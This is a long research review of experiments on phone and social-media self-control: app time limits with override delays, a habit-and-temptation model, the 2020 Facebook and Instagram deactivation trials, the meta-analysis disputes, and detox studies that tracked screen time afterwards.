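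Three weeks after handing out the tool, the researchers used a price list to measure how much participants valued it. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks. About 58 percent would give up something, and 20 percent more than $10. Someone who always stuck to their plans would have no reason to pay for limits on their own phone, so Allcott and colleagues take these sums as evidence that people know they have a self-control problem.

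However, the amount people would pay for the tool was a poor indicator of who had the most trouble. In the online appendix, Allcott and colleagues report that its correlation with signs of addiction at the start was only 0.08. People with more of those signs did tend to set stricter limits, with a correlation of 0.24.

The way participants received the tool also contributed to the high take-up. In a survey, they stated what limit they would like on each of the six apps, and were then encouraged to enter those limits on their phones. At the start, only 23 percent had said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

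Participants kept the tool until the study ended, so the limit arm cannot show what happens to use when people lose their limits.

### How hard a limit should be to override

A limit that users can't override may shut them out of an app they urgently need and lead them to abandon the tool, while one they can override instantly may not restrain anyone. Allcott and colleagues call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility, and they tested it by randomly dividing the limit group into five equal parts of about 230 people. When an app's time ran out, one part could override the limit immediately, three had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes first, and the last could not override it. People who chose to override also entered how many extra minutes they wanted.

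The waiting time is meant to separate a real need from a passing temptation. Suppose a woman has set a 30-minute limit on Instagram. If she can override it immediately, she decides while the next video is a tap away. With a two-minute wait, she is deciding whether to use Instagram two minutes from now. If temptation works only on what is immediately available, she will choose much as she did when she set the limit. She can still get back in to answer an important message.

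How long the wait needs to be depends on how long temptation lasts. In the plan they filed before the results came in, Allcott and colleagues wrote that comparing the delays would help measure this. If temptation passes within two minutes, a two-minute wait should restrain people about as well as a 20-minute one, with less inconvenience. If it lasts an hour, even a 20-minute wait may annoy people without restraining them much.

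Allcott and colleagues planned to compare how strict a limit people set under each delay, how often they overrode it and how much their use fell, but they have not yet published these comparisons. Their main paper combines all five versions, and the charts by delay in the 2020 plan contain only pilot or simulated data. The 2026 brief lists *Flexibility through Delay*, a paper on the subject with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, as in preparation, and describes the right level of friction as an open question.

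Even limits that people could not override did not make them leave the study. Allcott and colleagues report that 93 to 95 percent of the people in each version completed the last survey, with no significant difference between versions. But participants had a financial reason to stay, and everyone could switch the limits off permanently without leaving. About 4 percent of the whole limit group did so, though the researchers do not break that figure down by delay.

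The 22-minute reduction in the main results is an average across five versions of the tool that differed widely. Some people could override their limit at once, so it was little more than a reminder, like most limits built into phones. Others could not use the app again that day. The average doesn't show whether most of the effect came from the enforced waits or from choosing a target and getting a warning, which a designer would need to know when deciding how much friction to add.

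### A model of habit and temptation

To estimate how much of people's use comes from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which people have habits and temptations and are only partly aware of both. As in the small model earlier, x is use in one period (here three weeks, measured in hours a day) and S is the stock of past use. The share that carries over, set to 0.5 there, is now an unknown, r:

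S(next) = r·(S + x)

In advance, the person values a period's use, in dollars, at

w·x + c·S·x − (k/2)·x²

Here w is the value of the first moments of use when there is no habit, c is the extra appeal that past use gives to present use, and k is how quickly additional time loses its value. The researchers' full version also has a term for any direct effect of past use on a person's welfare, but that term does not affect the choice described here.

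When the period arrives, temptation adds g·x to this value, or g dollars for every hour, which the person would not have counted in advance. People carry on until a little more use adds nothing, so

x = (w + g + c·S) / k

Temptation therefore raises use by g/k in the short run. The h of the earlier model is c/k.

The payment arm can be used to calculate k, the hourly charge divided by the number of hours by which it reduced use. Losing $2.50 for each hour of use reduced use by 55.9 minutes, or 0.932 hours, so k is 2.50 divided by 0.932, or about 2.68.

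The two periods after the payment supply r and h:

19.2 = h·r × 55.9

12.3 = h·r × 19.2 + h·r² × 55.9

The second equation has two terms because both the remaining effect of the paid weeks and the lower use in the weeks just after them reduced use in the later period. Solving the two equations gives r ≈ 0.30 and h ≈ 1.15. Both estimates are rough, and the 95 percent confidence interval for h runs from 0.6 to 3.3.

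The results from the group that could set limits give an estimate of g. Limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, a day in the first three weeks. If they removed temptation completely, g/k is 0.405 and g is about $1.09 an hour. Before habits change, a charge of that size would reduce use to the amount people would have chosen in advance.

The researchers also measured how much of this temptation people expect. At each of three surveys, participants saw Phone Dashboard's record of how much they had used the six apps over the past three weeks, and were offered a small reward for accurately predicting their use over the next three. Those with neither the payment to cut back nor the limit-setting tool underestimated their use by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. Raising the prediction reward from $1 to $5 had no clear effect on the average prediction. In the model, the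 underestimate is worth about 27 cents an hour, which implies that people foresee roughly three-quarters of their temptation.

Even an average error of 6 minutes could matter, because people who underestimate their future use may set their limits too loosely or see no need for them. Individual errors were also often larger than this average. Among people offered the smaller reward, the typical prediction was about 35 minutes a day too high or too low.

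The model includes a separate number between 0 and 1 for inattention to habit. At 0, people take full account of how today's use will affect tomorrow's, and at 1 they choose as if it would have no effect. Because participants cut back so little before the payment began, Allcott and colleagues estimate the number at about 0.9. They set it to 1 in their main calculation, so the equation for x contains nothing about the future.

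### From 24 minutes a day to 48

Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would use the six apps 31 percent less if they had no self-control problems. Limits reduced use by only 16 percent, and the difference between the two figures comes from habit.

Suppose temptation disappears for good. Use falls by 24.3 minutes a day at first, which weakens the habit, which lowers use again. In the long run, the stock settles at r/(1 − r), or 0.43, times the level of use. Each minute by which use falls then removes a further 1.15 × 0.43 = 0.49 minutes, which removes 0.49 of that, and so on. The total is

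24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

and 48 minutes is 31 percent of the 153 that people started with. The experiment measured about half of this reduction, and the model supplies the other half.

The second half is open to doubt, because the limit group did not behave as the model predicts. If lower use weakened people's habits in this way, the limits should have reduced use more over time. The estimates above imply that the reduction would grow from 24 minutes a day to about 41 by the last three weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 in the final week.

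Allcott and colleagues point out this tension and offer two explanations. Habits may respond differently to payments and to limits. The 31 percent estimate could then be too high, because it applies a habit measured with payments to a reduction achieved with limits. Or people may gradually have lost the motivation to keep to their limits, which would have hidden the weakening of the habit, and the estimate could still be right. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, so the observed 16 percent is better supported than the estimated 31 percent.

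Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes the limits removed all temptation, even though people often overrode them. When the researchers estimated temptation in other ways, such as from what people would pay for the tool, they got about $1 to $3 an hour, so their main figure of $1.09 is near the bottom of the range. Weighting the sample to look more like US adults also raises the estimate. And the model leaves out the way people draw their friends online, which would spread one person's overuse to others.

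Some of the model's assumptions could bias the estimate in either direction. It assumes that each extra minute loses value and habits fade at constant rates, and that people's use had stabilized before the study. That last assumption is hard to accept for April 2020, when 88 percent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. The model also assumes that the limits worked only by removing temptation. If the guided survey led some people to set stricter limits than they would have chosen unprompted, part of the 24 minutes is due to the survey.

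People can use an app too much and still gain more from it than they lose. Using the same model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average person $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limit tool. In their 2026 brief, they scale this up to about $20 billion a year for all American users of social media. They compare it with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond anything they pay.

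### Differences between people

The effect varies widely around the 48-minute average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. (A 2022 version of the paper puts the first group at 26 percent.) Allcott and colleagues worked out this spread from how strict a limit each person set. This method probably misses people who overuse their phone without realising it, because they set no limit and so look the same as people who have no problem.

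Both the payment and the limits brought benefits two to three times as large for people who had shown more signs of addiction at the start, and for those who had been keener to cut down. The benefits were measured on a combined index of addiction symptoms, wellbeing and satisfaction with phone use. Allcott and colleagues argue that this is a reason to prefer tools people can choose for themselves over a single rule for everyone.

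### Effects on wellbeing

The payment raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD, as much as the four-week break from Facebook did in 2018. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant. Correcting for testing several outcomes raises the p-value of the payment result from 0.026 to 0.09. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither the payment nor the limits had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

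The effects on people's relationship with their phones were clearer. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of phone use or using the phone longer than they had meant to. These signs fell by 0.16 standard deviations with the payment and 0.08 with the limits. Both groups also reported a smaller gap between how much they used their phones and how much they wanted to.

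The limits reduced use by less than half as much as the payment but did better on one survey question. People with the limit tool became more likely to say that their phone made their life better, by 0.16 SD, while the payment made almost no difference. Allcott and colleagues note that limits could improve survey answers by giving people a feeling of control, separately from any reduction in use. If that happened here, setting their own limits can lead people to like a product more even as they use it less.

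### How far the results carry

The pandemic left people with fewer other ways to spend their time, so it affects more than the assumption about stable use. But participants' answers about their phone use in 2019 and early 2020 differed only modestly. They said they would have liked to cut their 2019 use by about 5 percentage points more than their early 2020 use, which suggests that the lockdown months did not create the self-control problem. The effect of the limits also stayed fairly stable as conditions changed between May and July.

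The products have changed further since the experiment. Allcott and colleagues single out short-video feeds, which have spread across platforms and may be among the most engaging features in social media. Facebook was the app participants most wanted to use less in 2020, and the researchers think this is probably different today.

The participants were also volunteers, and none were under 18. The main effects were similar among participants under 30, whose average age was 24, but Allcott and colleagues do not extend their findings to children. They suggest that younger people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own self-control problems. Teenagers may also not have a settled view of how much social media is good for them. If so, a tool that holds them to their own plans would be of little use.

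## Longer breaks from Facebook and Instagram, and the dispute over wellbeing

Participants in the paid phone study kept access to their apps. In early 2020, Allcott and Gentzkow joined a larger team that included researchers at Meta. That autumn, the team ran two experiments in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Allcott and colleagues published the results on mood in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in November 2026. People felt slightly better without Facebook, and perhaps without Instagram, and they used both platforms less after the break, according to Meta's records. Researchers still dispute whether such breaks improve wellbeing. This matters for later attachment because people who feel no better away from a platform have less reason to stay away.

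### The 2020 election experiments

Meta invited 10.6 million American Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users through a notice at the top of their feeds. Of these, 19,857 people joined the Facebook experiment and 15,585 joined the Instagram one. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned 27 percent of each sample to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and everyone else to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Meta funded the study but could not block publication, and the academics took no pay for it and had the final say over the analysis.

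Before the experiment, about 90 percent of participants used the platform on any given day. During the five weeks when only the six-week group had to stay away, the share stayed at about 90 percent among the controls and fell to 15 to 20 percent in the six-week group.

In the survey after the election, participants reported how much of the time over the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, choosing from five answers between "never" and "all of the time". A break from Facebook improved an index of the three by 0.060 SD and a break from Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, compared with 0.09 SD for the broader wellbeing index in the 2018 experiment. For both platforms, happiness improved most and anxiety least, and neither change in anxiety was statistically significant.

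Averaged over the three feelings and both platforms, the change comes to 0.038 of a step on the five-step scale. The same average would result if about 4 people in every 100 said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes" and nobody else changed their answer. Allcott and colleagues also compare their results with a review of 419 trials, in which psychological programmes such as mindfulness training improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook did about 22 percent as much, and leaving Instagram about 15 percent. (The 2025 working paper prints these two percentages in reverse order.)

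### Correcting for many tests

The researchers had listed 61 outcomes in advance, most of them political. Even if the break had affected none of them, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would have produced about three apparent effects by chance. Allcott and colleagues therefore calculated a q-value for each result, which is roughly the share of false positives to expect if that result and all those with stronger evidence are accepted.

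For Facebook, the q-value was 0.002, far below the researchers' threshold of 0.05. For Instagram, the p-value was 0.016, but after correction the q-value was 0.139, above the threshold. The size of this correction depends on how many outcomes count as part of the same study, and a reader interested only in mood could reasonably use the uncorrected figure.

Dropout also makes the Instagram result less certain than the Facebook one. In both experiments, the six-week group was about two percentage points more likely than the controls to finish the survey. When the researchers removed the extra finishers in the way least favourable to their finding, the improvement stayed above zero for Facebook but not for Instagram.

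### Age, sex and the time people got back

Leaving Facebook seemed to help people aged 35 and over more than younger people. Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for young men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. The researchers had not planned these comparisons for mood and did not correct them for multiple testing. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, and when Allcott and colleagues tested directly for a difference between the four Instagram groups, the p-value was 0.062. The result for young women fits a common worry about Instagram but needs another experiment to confirm it.

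About a quarter of participants had usable records from an app that tracked their phone use. Those who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who quit Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, and other apps took up essentially all of that time. The increases were spread across several apps, including TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, with each gaining only a few minutes.

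People who quit Facebook in 2018 reported that they also spent less time on other social media. The logs from 2020 are a reason to doubt those reports, although the 2018 and 2020 groups could have behaved differently.

If people felt better while spending almost as long on their phones, the improvement probably came from something specific to Facebook or Instagram. In Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*, David Lazer, one of the researchers, called it "remarkable" that people who moved to other social media still felt better. If phone time barely changes, a break from one platform may also do little to weaken a general habit of reaching for the phone.

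### Use after the election

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), a companion to the paper on mood, reports how much people used the platforms after the election, which the mood paper does not. In late December, nearly two months after the payments stopped, a smaller share of the six-week group than of the controls was using the platforms. Over the whole period after the break, people who had left Facebook spent 23 percent less time on it than the controls did, and the reduction for Instagram was 15 percent.

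This is much better evidence of a lasting reduction than the 2018 experiment provided, because the times come from Meta's records, which include people who skipped the later surveys. The Facebook figure also matches the 23 percent reduction that the 2018 quitters reported from memory, which had seemed doubtful because their iPhones showed a reduction of 8 percent. The match makes a lasting cut of that size believable, but it doesn't prove that the earlier reports were accurate, because the 2020 break was longer.

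Closed accounts are also a weaker explanation in 2020, because Meta reactivated them automatically the day after the election, whereas in 2018 people had to reopen their accounts themselves. Some participants may still have deleted the app or forgotten a password. Others may have used a second account, which a third of the Instagram sample and 8 percent of the Facebook sample said they had.

The 23 and 15 percent are averages over about eight weeks, so on their own they don't show whether the habit slowly returned or people changed their minds lastingly. Allcott and colleagues did find one sign of learning, which was that people who had left either platform came to trust political information on it slightly less, while their trust in the other platform didn't change. The researchers suggest that time away may have made users more aware of how much poor or inaccurate information they had been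 seeing.

### What the pooled trials show

Several teams have published meta-analyses, which combine many trials into one estimate, of breaks from social media. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link with Mental Health?* (2024) and found no significant effect on mental health. Zach Rausch and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argue that social media harms young people, replied in a series of posts on After Babel. In *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, they blamed the null result on "a string of errors", including wrong effect sizes and sample sizes.

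After Babel acknowledged that critics objected to Rausch and Haidt's own calculation because it averaged the trials without weighting them by size. Weighting can greatly change the result. For example, one trial of 140 people found an improvement of 0.47 SD, while the 2020 Facebook experiment, with 17,802 people in the final survey, found 0.060 SD. The simple average of these two results is about 0.27, but the average weighted by number of people is 0.063. The statistician Matthew Jané, in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response*, called the reanalysis "completely inappropriate" and said it did not show that breaks of several weeks help.

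Later analyses mostly find a small benefit. Thrul and colleagues (2025), in *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions are providing...*, reanalyzed Ferguson's 27 studies, looking separately at breaks of a week or more. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined trials of reduced use with trials of complete breaks, as did the 2026 preprint *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*. The French study *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pooled its result with those of earlier Facebook deactivation experiments. But Lemahieu and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction*, included only complete breaks and found no effect.

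| Analysis | Trials included | Pooled improvement (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrul and colleagues | Breaks or cuts of a week or more, from Ferguson's 27 studies | 0.16 |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | Complete breaks only | No effect found |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | 0.17 (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.27) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | Depression 0.22, anxiety 0.19, wellbeing 0.36 |
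| *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* | Facebook deactivation only | 0.05 |

The analyses draw on overlapping sets of trials, so their results are not independent. Their conclusions also differ more than their effect sizes do. Burnell and colleagues interpret an effect of 0.17 as "only weak support" for restricting social media. The 2026 preprint reports effects not much larger on most measures, but estimates that a short-term reduction in use worldwide could relieve 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. That estimate extrapolates to the whole world from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and involved college-aged people. The preprint's effect of 0.36 for wellbeing is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.63.

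Small trials in this field tend to report larger effects. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments with breaks of at least a week, with a precision-weighted average effect of 0.11 SD. Publication bias may explain part of the difference from the 2020 result, since a small trial is more likely to be published if it finds an effect. Student volunteers may also gain more from a break than the average Facebook user. For someone who takes a break from only one platform, an effect of around 0.05 SD is a better guess than 0.17.

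### Four experiments in which few people kept to the cap

In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students to limit Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to 10 minutes each a day. They reported less loneliness, and fewer depressive symptoms among students who began with high levels of depression. A team at Carleton University tried to repeat this in four experiments for *Clinical Psychological Science*. More than 870 young adults took part, and most of those told to cut back exceeded their limits, according to *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026).

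The first three experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* involved 644 iPhone users under 30, who sent in screenshots of their screen time. They used social media for nearly three hours a day at the start, and the researchers generally asked those in the limit groups to keep to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Of the 346 people in these groups who provided later data, only 10 percent stayed under the limit in even one week.

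In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of the limit group never kept to the limit during the 21 days, and only two people kept to it every day. The group's use fell slightly, but not significantly more than the control group's. In all four experiments, wellbeing improved no more in the limit groups than in the control groups.

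These results are good evidence that telling young adults to cut down does not work, but they provide little evidence about the effects of actually cutting down, because the two groups ended up using social media for similar amounts of time. Scaling for noncompliance, as in the 2018 Facebook study, cannot solve this problem. If an instruction achieves only a tenth of the intended cut, researchers have to multiply both the measured effect and its margin of error by ten.

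Andrea Howard, the senior author, similarly sees no reason to expect an imposed limit to help young adults who are not especially motivated to change, but thinks those who want to cut down may still benefit from a personal plan and continued support. The participants in *Digital Addiction*, who chose their own limits and had an app to enforce them, reduced their use.

### The case against a real benefit

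Ferguson objects to the 2020 experiments mainly because the effects they found were small. In Nicastro's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), a *Reason* magazine article, Ferguson says a psychological effect must reach 0.21 SD to be distinguished from noise, and 0.41 SD before people might notice it in daily life. Both 2020 results are far below these thresholds. Ferguson adds that very large samples make many meaningless relationships statistically significant, that the three survey questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that the weeks before a presidential election are a poor guide to ordinary life.

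The warning about large samples applies better to surveys than to randomized experiments, because in surveys background factors such as age create slight correlations between almost any two habits. Using a fixed threshold of 0.21 SD would also mean dismissing smaller effects, however precisely an experiment measured them.

Participants' expectations are a harder problem, since participants know whether they have quit. Critics raised this problem about the one-week detox study, which had no control group, according to Newser's *Brief Social Media 'Detox' Can Improve Mental Health*. HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025) reports that anxiety symptoms fell by 16.1 percent in that study.

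In the 2020 experiments the controls also took a break, and the mood questions were three items in a long survey about politics, so participants were less likely to guess that the researchers cared about mood. But even a weak expectation could shift an average by 0.05 SD, and Allcott and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, so the critics' argument here is stronger than their argument about the thresholds.

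### The replies

Defenders of breaks argue that many trials are too short, so people answer the survey while they still miss the platform. Thrul and colleagues conclude that a break should last at least a week and may work best at about three weeks. Jané, in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, objects that such cut-offs are arbitrary and that it is better to treat length as a continuous measure. Even then, the pooled evidence is mixed, since the 2026 preprint found larger effects on depression in longer trials but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Trial lengths were not randomly assigned, so longer trials may differ in other ways. The largest experiment was also the longest, yet it found a small effect.

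Poor compliance is a good explanation for the results of the four experiments that capped use, but not for the small effects in 2020, when most people stayed away. Those effects may have been small because participants gave up only one platform. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, argue that blocking a wider set of apps could have had a larger effect. Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024), in *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?*, provide some support for this. People who restricted all digital media reported higher life satisfaction and less loneliness and stress, while those who restricted only social media reported few benefits and more negative emotion.

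Quitting alone also means losing touch with friends who stay. According to NYU Stern's summary, a chapter for the 2026 World Happiness Report calls this a "collective action trap" for teenagers. If so, an experiment that removes one person at a time would understate the benefit of everyone leaving together.

A small average may also hide a large benefit for a few people. If one person in ten improved by 0.6 SD and nobody else changed, the average would be 0.06, the same as the Facebook result. Dolan (2026), in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, reports on a study in which a one-hour cap reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) describes a population-based study that also suggests a benefit for heavy users with such symptoms. The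 2018 experiment also found larger benefits for people who started out feeling worse. But the much larger 2020 experiments found no significant difference by initial mood or by how heavily people had used the platform, so it remains unclear which people would get the large benefit.

### Feeling better and staying away

Breaks from Facebook improved mood more than breaks from Instagram, and later use of Facebook also fell more. This is consistent with people staying away because they felt better, but the difference in mood was small, and two platforms are too few to establish a pattern.

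The improvement in mood also seems too small to explain most of the later reduction in use. If only the 4 in 100 people whose answer moved up a step cut down, and they all quit permanently, average use would fall by about 4 percent, not by 15 or 23 percent. This comparison is crude, because the 4 in 100 is a net figure that could combine many people who felt better with some who felt worse. A weaker habit or lower trust in what the platform shows could also reduce use, even in someone whose mood never changed.

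People may also have reasons to stay away that a mood survey misses. Allcott and colleagues report in their 2026 brief that many people use social media more than they would prefer, and such people might value the extra time without feeling happier. Believing that a break was good for them could also lead people to cut down, whether or not the belief is accurate. About 80 percent of the 2018 quitters said their break had been good for them, far more than an average improvement of 0.09 SD would suggest.

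Researchers can randomly assign a break from Facebook, but not the improvement in mood that some people feel during it. The people who feel better may be those who needed Facebook least to begin with, so comparing their later use with that of people who felt worse would not show whether feeling better changed later use.

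## Phone and social media detox trials that tracked screen time afterwards

The 2020 experiments with Meta removed one platform at a time, and people spent much of the freed time on other apps. Several smaller trials restricted more, such as all social media apps or the phone's whole internet connection, and tracked use after the restriction ended. Average use climbed most or all of the way back, often within two weeks, but no trial found that it rose above its old level. Estimates of how much of the reduction lasted depend heavily on whether the trial still had a control group at follow-up.

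### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada. Their average age was 32, and 83 percent said they were motivated to use their phones less. Participants agreed to install Freedom, an app that blocked internet access on their phones, including over Wi-Fi, for two weeks. They could still call, text, and go online on a laptop or tablet.

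Unlike the Facebook experiments, this one paid people whether or not they complied with the two-week block on mobile internet, and most did not. Only 266 people (57 percent) set up the block, and 119 (about a quarter of the original group) kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The average results therefore include many people who had mobile internet for some or all of the two weeks. A third of participants also missed at least one of the three surveys, and this group began with worse mental health than those who completed all three.

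Castelo and colleagues randomly divided participants into two groups, which took turns blocking the internet. Participants uploaded screenshots of their phones' records of their screen time over the past week.

| Group | At the start (minutes a day) | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in weeks 1 and 2 | 314 | 161 (block on) | 265 (block over) |
| Blocked in weeks 3 and 4 | 336 | 322 (block not yet begun) | 190 (block on) |

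The two groups can be fairly compared for the first two weeks, when daily screen time fell by 153 minutes in the group with the block and by 14 minutes in the group still waiting for it. The block therefore cut screen time by about 139 minutes a day. After four weeks, the group that went first was still 49 minutes a day, or 16 percent, below its starting level. But the other group had its own block by then, so there was no unblocked group left for comparison.

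This is a drawback of a crossover design, in which every group gets the treatment at a different time. The design let the researchers test the block's immediate effects twice, but left them without a comparison group for its aftermath. The waiting group's use fell by 14 minutes before its members had blocked anything. If the other group's use drifted down by the same amount once or twice, the block would account for about 21 to 35 of the 49 minutes. That is only a guess, since the drift could also have stopped or reversed.

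Wellbeing followed a similar pattern, rising from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point index during the block, then slipping to 4.89 two weeks later, still significantly above where it began. The waiting group, which served as the control, rose from 4.45 to 4.54 in the first two weeks, so the immediate gain from the block was about 0.3 points larger. Castelo and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit lasted because people were still using their phones less. That is plausible, but neither the lasting benefit nor the lasting reduction in phone use could be compared with a control group.

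Castelo and colleagues report effects of around 0.5 on wellbeing and mental health. This figure is not on the same scale as the 0.060 SD from six weeks without Facebook, because the researchers compared people with their own earlier answers and divided the change by how much such changes varied, rather than by how much people's answers ordinarily differ. Participants also knew when they joined that the study was about how smartphones affect wellbeing, which the researchers acknowledge could have shaped their answers.

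### A two-hour limit for Austrian students

In *Smartphone screen time reduction improves mental health*, Pieh, Humer and colleagues (2025) studied 111 healthy students in Austria who used their phones for at least three hours a day. They randomly assigned the students either to stay within two hours a day for three weeks or to carry on as usual in a control group, which they kept throughout the study. Every Monday, both groups uploaded a screenshot of the previous week's screen time.

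In a trial by Pieh and colleagues, the group given a screen time limit went from 285 minutes a day to 129, while the control group stayed at about 265. Only 24 of the 58 people with the limit kept to it in all three weeks. In the first week after the limit ended, the limit group was back up to 226 minutes a day, compared with 270 in the control group. From the second week on, the researchers found no difference between the groups.

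The reduction in screen time faded quickly, but the Austrian trial was too small to show that it had disappeared completely. Individual screen times varied so much that, by a rough calculation, the difference between the groups had a standard error of about 18 minutes. The trial would usually have failed to detect a real difference of 20 or 30 minutes. In the paid phone study, which had nearly 2,000 participants, the average reduction over the first three weeks after payment was 19 minutes. The Austrian results are compatible with a similarly small remaining effect or with none.

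The students answered questions about their mood again six weeks after the limit ended.

| Measure | Group | At the start | End of the limit | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (0 to 27) | Limit | 7.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| | Control | 7.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Wellbeing (0 to 25) | Limit | 14.2 | 16.1 | 15.2 |
| | Control | 14.5 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Stress (0 to 100) | Limit | 40.4 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
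| | Control | 39.7 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Insomnia (0 to 28) | Limit | 8.8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| | Control | 9.3 | 9.8 | 10.5 |

When the limit ended, the limit group was doing better than the control group on all four measures. Six weeks later, it had lost about half of its improvement in depressive symptoms and wellbeing and two-thirds of its improvement in stress. Only the difference in insomnia was still statistically significant. Pieh and colleagues point out that this may have been because the control group's sleep had got worse.

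If some benefit did last, continued low phone use probably doesn't explain it, because the two groups had been using their phones for similar amounts of time for weeks. Students might, for example, have kept a better bedtime routine but made up the screen time during the day. The study recorded how long they used their phones but not when or for what.

Pieh and colleagues suggest several reasons why the students went back so fast, including the phone's appeal, fear of missing out, and the possibility that the students didn't notice their own improvement. Two points on a 27-point questionnaire is a clear difference between groups, but one person may attribute a two-point improvement to a good week. Someone who doesn't connect feeling better with using the phone less has little reason to keep the limit.

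### A control group whose use went up

The next trial shows that looking only at people who took the break can be misleading. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025) studied 67 students in Flanders over six weeks in May and June 2022. For the middle two weeks, 35 of them were limited to 30 minutes of social media a day, which they could divide among apps as they liked. The phone closed each app when its time ran out. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp had no limit.

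An app called MobileDNA logged students' phone use throughout, and the researchers turned off the screen that would have shown students their own figures. The researchers had recruited students who reported using social media for at least two hours a day, but the logged average was less than an hour and a half. The students may have overestimated their use or counted messaging and time on a laptop.

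| Social media use (minutes a day) | Two weeks before | Two weeks of the limit | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit group | 84 | 20 | 80 |
| Control group | 80 | 81 | 103 |

The limit led to a persistent reduction in social media use relative to the control group, but not relative to the limit group's own earlier use. The limit group's use after the limit was about 4 minutes lower than before, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.59), and Maerevoet and colleagues conclude that social media use "recovered completely". But the control group's use rose by 23 minutes over the same period. With the same increase, the limit group would have reached about 107 minutes, so its actual use was some 27 minutes, or a quarter, lower than expected.

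Maerevoet and colleagues tested the change within each group separately. The control group's rise was significant (p = 0.002) and the limit group's small fall was not. They do not report a test of whether the two changes differed, but a rough estimate from their published statistics gives the 27-minute difference a standard error of about 10 minutes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

By chance, control students used their phones significantly more at the start, for a total of 245 minutes a day compared with 198 in the limit group. If heavier phone users respond more strongly to the end of term or a change in timetable, the control group's social media use could have risen more even if neither group had had a limit. The study followed people for only two weeks after the limit ended, so it also can't show whether the gap in social media use closed later. The limit did not significantly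 improve self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or mood.

Without a control group, researchers would have wrongly concluded that a two-week limit had no lasting effect on use. In the trial by Castelo and colleagues, the untreated group's use drifted down instead of up, so a simple before-and-after comparison probably makes the block look more effective than it was. Researchers cannot know in advance which way untreated participants' use will drift.

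### A ten-week cap and a move to messaging

A longer restriction does not necessarily have longer-lasting effects. Collis and Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, tracked students at a European university for three academic terms. In the middle term, they asked a random half to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to a total of 10 minutes a day. Software blocked the sites after that, but students could turn the block off. Those who stayed under the limit all term could win a share of €1,000.

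The software worked fully only for the half of the sample with Android phones. Among these students, use of the three services fell from 21 to 8 minutes a day in the capped group and from 28 to 24 in the control group. Use of messaging apps, nearly all of it WhatsApp, rose from 25 to 29 minutes in the capped group and fell from 22 to 15 in the control group. Relative to the control group, the capped students therefore cut their social media use by about 9 minutes a day and increased their messaging by about 10. Their total time on phones and computers did not fall and was higher than the control group's.

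As in Ghent, much of the difference comes from a change in the control group, since the capped students' messaging rose by only 4 minutes. It is still plausible that they replaced some social media use with messaging, because someone who uses Instagram mainly to talk to friends can do that on WhatsApp instead. The Ghent students had a stricter cut in minutes and did not increase their messaging, but their limit lasted only two weeks.

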